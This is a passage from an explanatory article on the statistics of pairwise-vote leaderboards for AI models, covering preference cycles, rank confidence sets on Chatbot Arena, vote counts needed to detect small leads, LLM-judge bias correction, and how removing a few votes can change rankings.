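The test can also treat "A against B" and "B against A" as different contests. Makur and Singh include this option to detect home advantage in sport. Someone collecting preference data who records which answer appeared on the left could use it to detect whether raters favor one side of the screen.

Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, use a test closer to the misfit sum in the table. They fit the scores, square the difference between each pair's average result and its predicted result, weight each square by the pair's number of comparisons, and add them up. If the compared pairs form a tree, with no closed loops such as triangles, this sum is always zero and the test cannot detect any misfit.

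The new test is mainly for comparisons that record the size of each win, such as the points difference in a match. The standard method, which Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith introduced in 1940, counts cyclic triangles. In a simulation with 30 items and ten comparisons per pair, two overlapping triangles were strongly cyclic. The count of cyclic triangles detected the problem 8% of the time, a version that used the size of each win 50%, and the new test 82%. When the cycles were half as strong, the new test's detection rate fell to 37%, even with three cyclic triangles.

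In another simulation, neighbouring items had 20 comparisons and most other pairs had two or three, much like a leaderboard where popular pairs get most of the votes. A weak cycle among well-compared items was significant 11% of the time when the sum covered every pair, and 69% of the time when it covered only pairs with at least 20 comparisons. A leaderboard analyst could likewise set a minimum number of votes per pair, preferably before looking at the results.

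Singh and Davidov applied their test to nine seasons of American professional basketball and rejected the single scale in every one. The teams in cycles changed a good deal from year to year, so a significant result is a weak guide to which items will form cycles in new data. A team in a cycle had a 51% chance of being in one the next season, compared with 39% for other teams. Singh and Davidov also give a Bradley-Terry version for win-or-lose votes. It worked in early experiments, but they do not regard it as fully satisfactory because the underlying theory was built for results that record the size of each win.

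### Misfit and cycles in real data

*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) is the largest check on votes about AI systems, covering 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena. Votes between two versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. The multiplier was 1.26 for models of different sizes from the same generation and 1.12 for other models from the same laboratory. Assuming the multiplier applies to the log-odds, a predicted win rate of 60% between two versions would actually be about 64%.

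The proposed explanation is that nearly identical models share most of their qualities, so raters decide on the few details that differ. Models from different laboratories differ in many ways, and some of these differences can favor one model while others favor the other. Developers often care most about comparing a new version with the old one, and the scores understate the difference most in that comparison.

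Correcting the misfit hardly changed the order of the leaderboard. Bakshi and colleagues added four to six parameters to the ranking model, which roughly halved the error in the odds between related AI models on votes held back for testing. The ranking model also predicted votes better, mostly because it handled ties better. When they applied the same correction to newly released AI models, the gains in head-to-head odds were too small for their test to confirm. On this evidence, someone who only wants the order can mostly ignore this kind of misfit, but someone who wants to know how often a new version will beat the old one should count the direct votes between the two.

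That result concerns human votes, but it does not show how often human preferences form cycles, because the majority preference is the same at a win rate of 64% as at 60%. Cycle rates for people judging AI answers are hard to find, probably because few datasets ask people to judge every pair among three or more answers.

LLM judges are cheap enough to compare every pair in a set of answers. In *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues generated ten answers to each question with Llama 3 70B and asked several older models to judge the pairs. GPT-4o's choices contained at least one cycle for 64% of the programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark and 38% of the mathematics problems in MATH.

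Even a low error rate can produce cycles this often. Ten answers make 45 pairs, and one wrong choice between two answers that are not neighbours in the order creates a cycle. If a judge had a settled order but picked the wrong answer at random on 3% of pairs, about two thirds of questions would contain a cycle. With an error rate just over 1%, 38% of questions would. Errors are probably also more common between answers of nearly equal quality. If several of the ten programs are correct, the judge may have no real basis for ordering them, and a cycle among them does little harm. The share of cyclic triangles would be more informative than the share of questions with any cycle, since it can be compared with the 25% expected from random choices.

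### Why one judgment per pair defeats the tests

A typical training set has only one vote per pair, so it contains none of the information these tests need. With one vote, the coin-flip calculation gives (1 − 0.5)² / 0.25 = 1 if the answer wins and (0 − 0.5)² / 0.25 = 1 if it loses. Every pair contributes 1 however the raters vote, so the sum always equals the value expected from coin flips.

The goodness-of-fit test fails for a different reason. If each answer appears in only one pair, 1,000 answers form 500 separate pairs and no triangles. Whatever choices people make, some set of scores will then fit them perfectly, so the test has no degrees of freedom. A perfect fit on such data is not evidence that people's preferences follow a single scale.

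Singh and Davidov show that when every pair is compared only once, their statistic measures cycles and random variation together. Separating them requires knowing either how large the random variation is or which few items are likely to be cyclic. Counting cyclic triangles still works, but in their simulation it had little power even with ten comparisons per pair.

A lack of cycles can also be an artefact of how the data were collected, because a cycle can appear only if raters judge each pair separately. If raters score each answer on a slider and the collector converts the scores into comparisons, every triangle is transitive by construction. The same is true if raters put four answers in order and the data set stores the six resulting pairs.

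The remedy is to collect a small extra sample with a different design, such as 50 prompts with three answers each and 20 votes on every pair, for a total of 3,000 votes. The misfit sum for each prompt has one degree of freedom, and the 50 sums can be added together. If the answers to every prompt formed a cycle in which each beat the next 55% of the time, this design would detect the cyclic pattern about 80% of the time. It would be less sensitive if only some prompts were cyclic. The collector should also use different raters for the three pairs in a triangle, or account for repeated raters when simulating the cut-off.

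Without such a sample, a rough substitute for the coin-flip test is to train a reward model on part of the data and check whether it predicts more than half of the remaining choices. If it does, the choices are not random, but they may still not fit a single scale.

### Alternatives to a single scale

For a few models, the simplest alternative is to publish the win rate for each pair. Three models make three pairs and ten make 45, which still fit in a readable grid. Readers can then see that C beat A in the example, which the scores don't show.

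Another option is to keep the scores and report the cyclic part next to them. Singh and Davidov split the results into a part that scores can explain and a part that forms loops. In the example, the scores put A ahead of B and B ahead of C by 0.07 each on the log-odds scale, while the loop adds 0.34 to every step. The loop is about five times as large as the gap between neighbours, so the order deserves little weight. If the loop were a tenth of the gap, most users could ignore it.

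When cycles come from groups with different tastes or from different kinds of task, a separate ranking for each group or kind of task is more informative than a single ranking. For example, of the 100 consistent raters described earlier, 45 put A first, 40 put C first and 15 put B first, but the pooled scores place B above C.

If the user needs one order anyway, a program can look for the one that contradicts the fewest votes, as the sign estimator does. In the example, that order is A > B > C. It contradicts 40 votes for B over A, 40 for C over B and 55 for C over A, or 135 of the 300. The next-best orders, B > C > A and C > A > B, each contradict 145.

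Hu and colleagues use a fast approximation of this method, because finding the exact best order is impractical with many items. They tested it by having the language model Qwen2-72B choose the best of ten answers on five benchmarks. The chosen answers averaged 53.9% with Bradley-Terry scores and 55.0% after the approximation removed the cycles. Adding up the choices of three smaller judges gave 54.9%, and removing the cycles from that total raised the average to 57.0%. These gains are small, which suggests that the cycles did little harm to the choice of the best answer.

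A ranking can also leave some pairs unordered. Hu and colleagues compare their method with one that abstains on disputed pairs, and the abstaining method averaged 53.9% on the same benchmarks. Abstaining is less useful when someone must pick a single answer, but it suits a published ranking. In the example, tying A, B and C would describe the data better than any order of the three.

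## Putting error bars on ranks

Even when one scale fits the votes, ranking models by score gives each its own position, however small the gaps between scores. A rank confidence set gives each model the range of positions that the votes do not rule out at a stated confidence level, usually 95%. If a model in third place has a set of 2 to 7, its true position may be anywhere from second to seventh.

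### How Arena reports positions

Chatbot Arena was later renamed LMArena and is now called Arena. Its visitors compare two answers and vote for one of them, a tie, or "both bad". In *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) analysed a public release of about 140,000 of these votes on models from 2025 and earlier. They kept the 45 models with more than 2,000 comparisons each, counted "both bad" as a tie, and fitted Bradley-Terry scores with a method from Arena's published code, Arena-Rank.

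Each score comes with a 95% interval. Chatbot Arena originally found these intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing a new set of votes at random from the real ones, with some repeated and others left out, and then refitting the scores. After many rounds, the middle 95% of a model's scores forms its interval. Arena-Rank can also calculate the intervals from a formula for the standard errors, which takes much less computing.

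Arena shows a "rank spread" beside each position. One rule reproduces all 45 spreads that Neuhof and Benjamini list. A model's best rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals are entirely above its own, and its worst is 45 minus the number whose intervals are entirely below. Gemini 2.5 Flash ranks eighth by score, with an interval from 1,058 to 1,070 points. Three models' intervals are entirely above that and 37 are entirely below, so its spread is 4 to 8.

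Specialised leaderboards have fewer votes and far wider ranges of possible ranks. On Arena's mathematics leaderboard in October 2026, the first-placed model had a rank set from 1 to 29, and the top five models averaged 27 possible ranks each (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*).

The size of a lead depends on how the analyst counts ties. A common method counts each tie as half a win for both models. Suppose a quarter of the votes between A and B are ties, and A scores 51.4% by this method, a lead of 10 Elo points. If the analyst drops the ties, A wins 51.9% of the remaining votes and its lead grows to 13 points. Leads are therefore comparable only between rankings that treat ties the same way.

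### How many votes a small lead needs

In the Arena release, 38 of the 44 gaps between neighbouring models are smaller than 10 Elo points. A 10-point lead, with its win rate of 51.4%, is only 1.44 percentage points better than a tie. With n direct votes, the standard error of a win rate near one half is 0.5/√n. To reach the 95% level, the lead has to be 1.96 standard errors, which gives

n = (1.96 × 0.5 / 0.0144)², or the roughly 4,600 votes mentioned earlier.

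With that many votes, the expected result falls exactly on the threshold, so a study would miss the lead half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the true lead must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors, which takes about 9,500 votes.

| True lead (Elo points) | Win rate | Votes for a 50% chance of detection | Votes for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50.7% | 18,600 | 37,900 |
| 10 | 51.4% | 4,600 | 9,500 |
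| 20 | 52.9% | 1,160 | 2,380 |
| 50 | 57.1% | 190 | 390 |
| 100 | 64.0% | 50 | 100 |

Counting ties as half-wins reduces these numbers because a tie adds almost no scatter. If a quarter of votes are ties and the average result is still 51.4%, the two figures for a 10-point lead fall to about 3,500 and 7,100.

A leaderboard also uses A's and B's results against other models to estimate the gap between them. With ten models of similar strength and equal numbers of votes on every pair, about 930 votes per pair estimate that gap as precisely as 4,600 direct votes would. This reduction depends entirely on the Bradley-Terry model, which underestimates how decisively one version of an AI system beats another version of the same system. A developer comparing two versions should therefore still plan for the number of votes a direct comparison needs.

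### Why score intervals do not give rank intervals

A model's rank depends on the differences between its score and every other model's, and each difference has its own standard error. If two scores have independent standard errors of 5 points, their difference has a standard error of √(5² + 5²), or 7.1 points. Two score intervals can therefore overlap even when the difference between the models is clear. In the Arena release, Magistral Medium's interval is 878 to 903 and Mistral Small 3.1's is 900 to 920. These overlap, so Arena's rule doesn't determine which model ranks higher. But the gap is 19.6 points with a standard error of about 8.0, which is 2.4 standard errors and enough to separate two models.

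For a model with many close rivals, the overlap rule is instead too lenient. When two scores are equally precise, their 95% intervals separate once the gap exceeds about 2.77 standard errors of the difference. That is a strict threshold for one comparison, but a model on this board has 44 rivals, and each comparison adds another chance of falsely claiming that two models differ.

Neuhof and Benjamini control this risk with Holm's correction, which compares a model with its rivals one at a time, starting with the clearest difference. One round tests whether the model beats each rival. The first comparison must be significant at a level of 2.5% divided by 44, the next at 2.5% divided by 43, and so on, and testing stops at the first failure. Another round, also at 2.5%, tests whether any rivals beat the model.

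Claude Sonnet 4 shows how this widens a range. It scores 977 and clearly beats ten of the other 44 models. The next clearest case is o3-mini, which scores 15.5 points lower. The standard error of that gap is about 4.9 points, so the gap is 3.16 standard errors, just short of the 3.18 cut-off that applies with 34 rivals left to test. Claude Sonnet 4's worst possible rank among the 45 models is therefore 45 − 10 = 35. Arena's spread for it ends at 32, because its interval does not overlap with o3-mini's.

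Bootstrapping the ranks directly fails when models are tied. Suppose five models are equally good. One of them happens to come first in the collected votes, and because every bootstrap sample is drawn from those votes, it also tends to come first in the samples. The range of its bootstrap ranks can then be too narrow to include the other positions it could equally well hold. Neuhof and Benjamini ran simulations with test scores rather than votes, aiming for at least 90% coverage. Bootstrap intervals contained the true rank 98% of the time without ties but only 66% of the time with them, while the Holm intervals stayed above 98% in both cases.

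Before anyone ranked chatbots, the economist Magne Mogstad and colleagues found that rank sets built from separate score intervals can be much too wide, and that bootstrapped rank sets can contain the true rank less often than their stated confidence level. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai, 2026) cites this work.

### From score differences to three verdicts

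The sounder procedure builds confidence intervals for the differences between models' scores and makes them all valid at once. Suppose raters compare five models, A to E, with 1,000 votes on each of the ten pairs. The models' fitted scores are 40, 25, 12, 0 and −30 Elo points, and each difference has a standard error of about 7 points.

The analyst first needs a multiplier larger than 1.96, so that all ten intervals together contain their true differences 95% of the time. To find it, a computer draws random errors for the five scores, using the covariances from the fit, and records the largest of the ten differences after dividing each by its standard error. It repeats this thousands of times and takes the value that only 5% of the draws exceed, which is 2.73 for five equally precise scores. Each interval therefore extends about 19 points to either side of the estimated difference.

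Next, the analyst counts how many rivals are clearly above each model and how many are clearly below it. A rival is clearly above or below if the interval for the difference excludes zero. The model's best possible rank is one plus the first count, and its worst is five minus the second.

| Model | Score | Clearly above it | Clearly below it | Rank confidence set | In the top two? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
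| A | 40 | 0 | 3 | 1–2 | Certified in |
| B | 25 | 0 | 2 | 1–3 | Unresolved |
| C | 12 | 1 | 1 | 2–4 | Unresolved |
| D | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3–4 | Certified out |
| E | −30 | 4 | 0 | 5 | Certified out |

A model is certified in the top k if its worst possible rank is k or better, and certified out if its best possible rank is worse than k. Otherwise its membership is unresolved. If all ten intervals contain the true differences, every count is right, so every rank set and verdict is too. With the ordinary multiplier of 1.96, the intervals would extend only 13.6 points, and A's 15-point lead over B would have looked conclusive.

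Someone who cares about one model, chosen before seeing the results, needs only the four differences that involve it, so the multiplier drops to about 2.44. Statisticians call the result a marginal set, as opposed to simultaneous sets, which hold for all models together. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, warn that marginal sets lose their guarantee once someone selects a model because of its rank. A headline about whichever model came first therefore needs simultaneous sets.

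With enough votes, even a trivial gap becomes statistically significant. Neuhof and Benjamini suggest testing whether a gap exceeds a margin that matters in practice. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, several mid-ranked models each had only one possible rank. When the researchers ignored accuracy differences of less than 2 percentage points, the models' ranges of possible ranks overlapped. A leaderboard could do the same with a margin of, say, 10 Elo points, preferably chosen before anyone sees the scores.

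### How many positions stay open

On the 45-model Arena data, the Holm sets contain 8.2 positions on average, compared with 7.4 for Arena's own spreads. The two methods agree for 23 models, and the Holm set is wider for 21 and narrower only for Magistral Medium. Gemini 2.5 Pro is the only model that either method places in a single position. The Holm sets place eight models in the top ten and 27 outside it, which leaves ten models that could fill the other two places. The 95% confidence level applies to each model's set separately, so confidence that all 45 sets are correct is lower.

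Ranks are less certain when models are ranked separately for each kind of prompt. Avelar Menendez and colleagues added an amount to each model's score for every tag on the prompt, such as "Code" or "Creativity". They used ten models from the same Arena release and left out ties. For prompts with exactly one tag, the marginal sets contain 6.8 of the ten possible positions on average. Only two of the 100 sets contain a single position, placing Grok-4 first on "Specificity" and Amazon Nova-pro last on "Creativity".

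The rank sets are wide partly because they describe prompts with only one tag. Arena prompts often carry several, so a single-tag ranking may rest largely on the statistical model's assumption that tag effects add up. The sets were narrower for a typical mixture of coding tags, where Qwen-Max's set was 1 to 3 and Grok-4 was certified last. On creative prompts, Grok-4 was certified first, a reversal that a single global ranking would hide.

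In an earlier Arena collection of about 55,000 votes, Avelar Menendez and colleagues ranked five models at different prompt lengths. For prompts of 14 to 88 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), three models had a settled rank. Beyond 1,127 tokens, every model could hold any rank. The models may still have differed in quality on long prompts. The analysis assumes that scores change linearly with length, and the estimated slopes were too uncertain to extend that far.

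Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun (2026), in *Low Rank for Rank*, reduce the uncertainty by using votes on one task to help estimate scores on others. They assume that a few underlying abilities explain each model's scores on all tasks. With three abilities, each model has three numbers, each task has three weights, and a model's score on a task is the weighted sum of its numbers. For 30 models and ten Arena task categories, this leaves about 108 numbers to estimate instead of 290. Votes on coding can then make a model's estimated mathematics score more precise, to the extent that the two tasks draw on the same abilities.

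One test used 81,150 Arena votes to decide whether Gemini 2.5 Pro belonged in the top ten on each of the ten tasks. The pooled method resolved 87% of these decisions, compared with 61% for separate Bradley-Terry fits. With a fifth of the votes, the pooled method resolved 22% and the separate fits 4%. On mathematics alone, with all the votes, both methods always certified the model as top-ten, and the separate fit gave the narrower confidence set.

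Pooling also stopped helping to pick the top five once half of the votes were available. With 2% of the votes, the pooled list differed from the reference list by 58% and the separate list by 65%. With half of the votes, the differences were 22% and 20%. The reference came from separate fits to all the votes, which favours the separate method when data are plentiful. Even so, pooling looks most useful for small categories, and it could mislead if a model is especially good in only one category.

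Another kind of range covers the ranks a model might get on an untested task. Neuhof and Benjamini build it from the model's rank sets on existing tasks, cutting off the most extreme lower and upper ends. More votes per task narrow this range only up to a point, because the model's true rank varies from task to task. They did not calculate it for Arena because Arena's prompt categories overlap.

### Several votes from one user or prompt

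All of these intervals treat votes as independent, but votes from the same user tend to be correlated. This multiplies the variance of a win rate by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of votes per user and ρ is the correlation between two votes by the same user.

Suppose 950 users each compare models A and B ten times, giving the 9,500 votes from the earlier calculation. Let ρ be 0.1, which happens if users' personal chances of choosing A have a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points. The factor is 1.9, so the votes are equivalent to about 5,000 independent ones. The chance of detecting a 10-point lead falls from 80% to 53%. An analyst who ignored the dependence would also declare a winner between two tied models about 15% of the time, instead of 5%.

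The average number of votes per user can be misleading, since a few heavy users may supply much of the data. Bootstrapping users instead of votes addresses this, because each random draw then takes all of a person's votes or none. The same method works for repeated prompts and multi-turn conversations. Avelar Menendez and colleagues split multi-turn conversations into separate comparisons and treated them as independent, which may make their sets somewhat too narrow.

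Neuhof and Benjamini's study of MMLU shows how much the unit of analysis matters. Each model answered 100 questions in each of 57 subjects, with 100 wordings of the prompt. When the researchers treated each model's 570,000 answers as independent, the models were clearly separated. When they used the 57 subjects as the units instead, the ranges overlapped, and any of three models could have been fourth. The first analysis describes only this set of questions, but the second supports a claim about new subjects, which is closer to what most readers want from a ranking.

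### Choosing pairs while the votes come in

Chatbot Arena showed new and highly ranked models more often. An operator may also pair closely matched models to settle their order. When the choice of models depends on earlier votes, standard confidence intervals no longer contain the true value at their stated rate.

One reason is that early bad luck can have a lasting effect. If the site shows a new model less often after it loses its first few votes by chance, the model gets few later votes to correct its low estimate. A model that was lucky early on gets many votes, which bring its estimate back down toward its true level. Estimates therefore tend to be too low, especially for models with few votes.

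Uneven pairing also shifts the scores when the Bradley-Terry model does not fit, as in the earlier examples. Sargent and colleagues correct this by weighting each vote by one over the probability that the site would choose that pair at that moment. A vote on a pair with a 20% chance counts five times, and one on a pair with a 2% chance counts 50 times. The weighted scores estimate the ranking that would result if every pair counted equally. However, a few votes on rare pairs can dominate the result.

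The method works only if the site records those probabilities, keeps each above some minimum, and eventually settles on a stable policy. Sargent and colleagues also prove that if the chance of showing a pair shrinks to zero, no well-behaved estimator of its win rate can reach the usual precision, in which errors shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the total number of votes.

The guarantee for rank sets holds only at a time chosen in advance. If two models are tied, someone who checks the leaderboard at ten evenly spaced points and announces the first significant lead will be wrong about 19% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. Sequential methods stay valid however often someone looks, but they need wider intervals. Rank sets also do not account for a developer who tests several private entries and publishes only the best.

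### Correcting LLM-judge votes with human ones

LLM judges can supply votes cheaply, but they may be biased. Prediction-powered inference uses a small set of human votes to measure the bias and remove it. For one pair of models, the estimate is

A's win rate = human share for A + λ × (judge's share on all prompts − judge's share on the prompts that people rated)

The number λ, usually between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the judge gets. Suppose people choose A on 51% of 1,000 prompts, and the judge chooses A on 56% of the same prompts, a bias of 5 points towards A. On another 20,000 prompts without human votes, the judge chooses A 58% of the time. With λ = 1, the estimate is 51% + (58% − 56%) = 53%. The judge's bias cancels because it appears in both of its shares. The remaining 2 points reflect that the 1,000 rated prompts were slightly less favourable to A than prompts in general.

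The gain in precision depends on how often the judge matches individual human votes.

| Method | Standard error (percentage points) | Equivalent number of human votes |
|---|---|---|
| Human votes only | 1.58 | 1,000 |
| Judge matches 75% of votes, λ = 1 | 1.61 | 960 |
| Judge matches 75% of votes, λ = 0.48 | 1.38 | 1,300 |
| Judge matches 85% of votes, λ = 1 | 1.26 | 1,560 |
| Judge matches 85% of votes, λ = 0.67 | 1.15 | 1,900 |

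The weaker judge makes the estimate slightly worse at full weight but improves it modestly at the best weight. The noise ceiling limits how much even a perfect judge can add. Where that ceiling is 75%, twenty thousand verdicts from a perfect judge would be worth only about 300 human votes.

Sargent and colleagues extend this idea to a whole ranking with adaptively chosen pairs. They add the judge's predictions to the equations that determine the Bradley-Terry scores, and divide each human correction by the probability of choosing that pair. They also estimate a separate λ for each pair, so the judge gets little weight on pairs it compares poorly. With enough data, the total variance of the scores is never larger than with human votes alone. They then use the covariances of the corrected scores in the same procedure to produce simultaneous intervals, rank sets and verdicts.

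The researchers report narrower intervals and more certified positions on data built from real prompts, answers and judge scores. A site can also use the extra precision to show expensive or weak models at random less often, which cut costs by up to 53% in simulations.

The correction assumes the unrated prompts come from the same population as the rated ones. If people vote mainly on short questions and the judge also scores long documents, the correction misses the judge's bias on the documents. The method also treats human votes as the truth, so it removes the judge's differences from the raters but keeps any bias they share. If both favour longer answers, the corrected ranking will favour them too, with a smaller error bar.

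## Testing how few votes decide the order

Error bars describe how much a ranking would vary from one random sample of votes to another. An analyst can also look for the smallest group of collected votes whose removal would change the order. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) presents a fast way to do this for leaderboards that use the Bradley-Terry model. In a public release of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, removing two votes changed which model ranked first.

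### The data-dropping check

Checking every possible group is infeasible, because there are more than 10¹⁹⁴ ways to choose 57 votes out of 57,000. Huang and colleagues instead estimate the influence of each vote separately. They fit the scores to all the votes, choose two models, and use a standard formula to estimate a vote's influence, which is how much the gap between the two models' scores would change if that vote were removed.

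A vote's influence grows with its surprise, the difference between the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) and the win probability under the fitted scores. A model that leads a rival by 400 Elo points should beat it 91% of the time. The surprise is 0.09 if it wins and 0.91 if it loses, so removing a loss moves its score ten times as far as removing a win.

Suppose model A beats model B in 505 of 1,000 comparisons. The gap between their scores is ln(505/495), or 0.0200. Removing one of A's wins lowers it by about (1 − 0.505) / (1,000 × 0.505 × 0.495), or 0.00198. The gap is 10.1 times that size, so the formula predicts that the eleventh removal will put B ahead. This is correct, because ten removals leave the models tied at 495 wins each.

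To check a whole leaderboard, the analyst decides how many votes to remove, such as 1% of the total, and uses an approximate formula to pick the ones that do most to keep the leader ahead. These can come from comparisons between any two models. The analyst then refits the Bradley-Terry model without them. Because the refit is exact, any flip it produces in the ranking is real.

To test a top five or top ten, the program checks pairs with one model inside the list and one outside, starting with the narrowest gap, and stops at the first flip. It took under three minutes on a personal computer for about 50,000 votes. The program can miss flips, so a leaderboard that passes may still be fragile. Several votes may together support a gap even when none of them looks important alone, which statisticians call masking.

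### Results by leaderboard

The table shows how many human votes Huang and colleagues had to remove to change first place. The last column uses Arena's overlap rule, which lets several models share first place. There, any model joining or leaving that group counts as a change.

| Data set | Votes | Removed to change the top model | Removed to change the group sharing first place |
|---|---|---|---|
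| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 (0.003%) | 29 (0.05%) |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 29,845 | 28 (0.09%) | 125 (0.42%) |
| WebDev Arena (building web pages) | 10,501 | 18 (0.17%) | 160 (1.52%) |
| Search Arena (answers using web search) | 24,469 | 61 (0.25%) | 25 (0.10%) |
| MT-bench (expert raters) | 3,355 | 92 (2.74%) | 92 (2.74%) |

The models in the Chatbot Arena and MT-bench data date from 2023 and early 2024, so the results don't apply to the order of current systems. Further down the Chatbot Arena ranking, removing three votes changed the top five, and removing one changed the top ten. Rankings made from LLM judges' votes were not clearly more or less fragile. Rankings outside AI can be fragile too. Removing 17 of 109,892 professional basketball games changed the top team.

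MT-bench consists of 80 questions designed to tell models apart, and most of its 58 raters were graduate students. Huang and colleagues suggest that this careful choice of questions and raters makes its ranking harder to change than Chatbot Arena's. MT-bench also compares only six models, so fewer are close to first place. When the researchers excluded the second-placed model from the Chatbot Arena data, they had to remove 38 votes instead of two to change the leader. Excluding the second- through fifth-placed models raised the number to 63.

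### The two votes on Chatbot Arena

The top two models were GPT-4-1106-preview and GPT-4-0125-preview, versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 from November 2023 and January 2024. In both decisive votes, the second-placed version lost to much weaker models, Vicuna-13b and StripedHyena-Nous-7B. The paper's main discussion of the votes names GPT-4-1106-preview as the loser, but the appendix that reproduces the prompts and answers names GPT-4-0125-preview. The number of decisive votes is the same either way.

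One user asked how to write Python classes that others could install, and preferred a Vicuna answer that was cut off. Another wanted C++ projects for a student's CV and chose a list of general AI projects, many of them not tied to C++. Huang and colleagues had a newer model, GPT-5.1, compare the answers, and it rated the GPT-4 answer clearly better both times. Tamara Broderick, the study's senior researcher, told MIT News that the users may have misclicked, not paid attention, or not known which answer was better.

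This doesn't justify deleting the votes. If a strong model beats a weak one 90% of the time, it should lose one comparison in ten, and some of those voters will have had good reasons. An analyst who removed one model's surprising losses but kept the other models' would bias the ranking towards that model. Any other loss to the same opponent would also have had the same influence as either of the two votes, because the Bradley-Terry fit doesn't use the text of the answers.

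### Fragility and statistical significance

A lead can disappear when a small share of votes is removed and still be unlikely to be due to chance. Suppose model A wins a share p of n direct votes against model B. The models tie once the analyst removes (2p − 1) × n of A's wins. A's lead is (2p − 1) × √n standard errors from a tie, so the share of votes that must be removed is the number of standard errors divided by √n.

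| Votes | A's share | Standard errors from a tie | Votes to remove for a flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50.5% | 1 | 101 (1%) |
| 1,000,000 | 50.5% | 10 | 10,001 (1%) |
| 10,000 | 51% | 2 | 201 (2%) |
| 1,000,000 | 50.1% | 2 | 2,001 (0.2%) |

With a share of 50.5%, removing about 1% of the votes flips the order at both 10,000 votes and a million, even though chance could easily explain the lead only at 10,000. Equally certain leads can also differ in fragility, as the two leads of two standard errors do. Large leaderboards can detect tiny leads, so they will often look fragile in percentage terms. Size also explains part of MT-bench's apparent advantage. It has about a seventeenth of Chatbot Arena's votes, so for an equally certain lead the share to remove would be about four times as large.

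If 1% of voters always chose A and everyone else split evenly, A would get 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.5, or 50.5% of the votes. So even when a million votes rule out chance, that 1% could have produced A's whole lead. In that case, someone choosing a model for users without the same habit would have little reason to prefer A.

Chance is enough to explain the order of the top two models on Chatbot Arena. Huang and colleagues also removed votes at random, in 100 trials per data set. When they removed 1% of the votes, the leader changed in 23 trials on Chatbot Arena and in none on the other data sets. Removing 0.1% changed the Chatbot Arena leader in three trials. Randomly removing 1% of the votes typically shifts the gap between two models' scores by about a tenth of its standard error, so 23 changes imply that the gap was only about 0.07 standard errors. The trials at 0.1% give nearly the same figure.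 The two GPT-4 versions were effectively tied, and a new sample of votes would have put each of them first about half the time.

Huang and colleagues argue that near-ties aren't the whole explanation, because the groups based on bootstrap intervals also changed after small removals. But these groups have a sharp boundary too, so removing only a few votes can bring in a model whose interval just misses the leader's. This happened on Chatbot Arena, Vision Arena and Search Arena, where a new model joined those sharing first place. The change on WebDev Arena is more serious because its sole leader lost that status, although this required removing 1.5% of the votes.

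Their better argument is that the intervals assume independent votes from the population of interest. Visitors to a leaderboard may not resemble a company's customers, for example. The data-dropping check doesn't need this assumption because it describes only the votes at hand. But it tests only the worst case, and careless voters are unlikely to make exactly the mistakes that change the ranking most.

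### Replacing votes with random ones

Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, simulated careless voting. They took the same release of Chatbot Arena votes, which covers 64 models, treated its ranking as correct, and replaced 1%, 5% or 10% of the votes with random choices. They then tracked three arbitrarily chosen models. With 10% random votes, Llama-2-13b-chat rose from 39th to 34th, Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 fell from 36th to 41st, and Llama-2-7b-chat stayed 21st.

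Random votes shrink leads on average but don't reverse them, so moves of five places in opposite directions come from chance in a particular draw. Models in this release average about 1,800 votes each, which gives a model's score a standard error of roughly 8 Elo points. Replacing a tenth of those votes at random typically moves the score by about 4 points. The large changes in rank mainly reflect how close the models' scores were in that part of the table. Zhao and colleagues give one rank per model at each rate, so their results don't show how much the moves would vary between draws.

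They also doubt that a leaderboard could identify careless voters by checking who disagrees with other voters. They asked four committed computer science students to judge answers to open-ended questions, with clear guidelines and unlimited time. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, ranged from −0.12 to 0.27, so even careful raters can disagree enough to look careless. Comparing each user's overall ranking of models with everyone else's might work better, but it needs far more votes per person than Chatbot Arena typically gets. Deliberate manipulation is a separate risk, because votes that all favour one model move its rank more reliably than random votes do.

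Zhao and colleagues would keep honest votes on questions where the better answer is a matter of taste, because these votes show that the models are about equally good for many requests. But when such questions make up most of the data, they can hide real differences on the rest.

### Lists that can grow at the boundary

A ranking method can handle fragile cut-offs by letting the length of its list vary. Liang, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Assumption-free stability for ranking problems*, propose the inflated top-k, which returns at least k items and adds more when the items competing for last place are nearly tied. They call a method stable if removing any one vote, with a small fraction of votes excepted, leaves at least k of the original items on the list. An ordinary top-k list can fail this test when the items in places k and k + 1 are nearly tied, because one vote can swap them.

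The method has one setting, ε, the size of the change in scores that the list should withstand. An item joins the list if some set of scores, at a straight-line distance of less than ε from the real ones, would place it in the top k by a margin of ε/√2. To build the list, the method keeps the top k − 1 items and then works out which of the others could take the last place. The list grows beyond k items only if the scores in places k and k + 1 differ by less than ε/√2.

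For example, 1,000 people each name their favourite of four models. A gets 40%, B 21%, C 20.5% and D 18.5%. Removing any ten votes, or 1%, can shift the shares by at most √2 × 1%, or 1.41 percentage points. An analyst who wants the list to withstand such a removal sets ε just above 1.41 points. Gaps of up to about one point then count as too close. B and C are half a point apart, so the "top two" contains A, B and C but not D. If C had trailed B by 1.5 points, the list would have been A and B.

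Liang and colleagues prove their guarantee without assuming anything about how the votes arose or how far apart the true scores are. They also prove that the list is no longer than necessary, in that no comparable method returns exactly k items more often. A companion method does the same for full rankings by returning every order that the near-ties allow.

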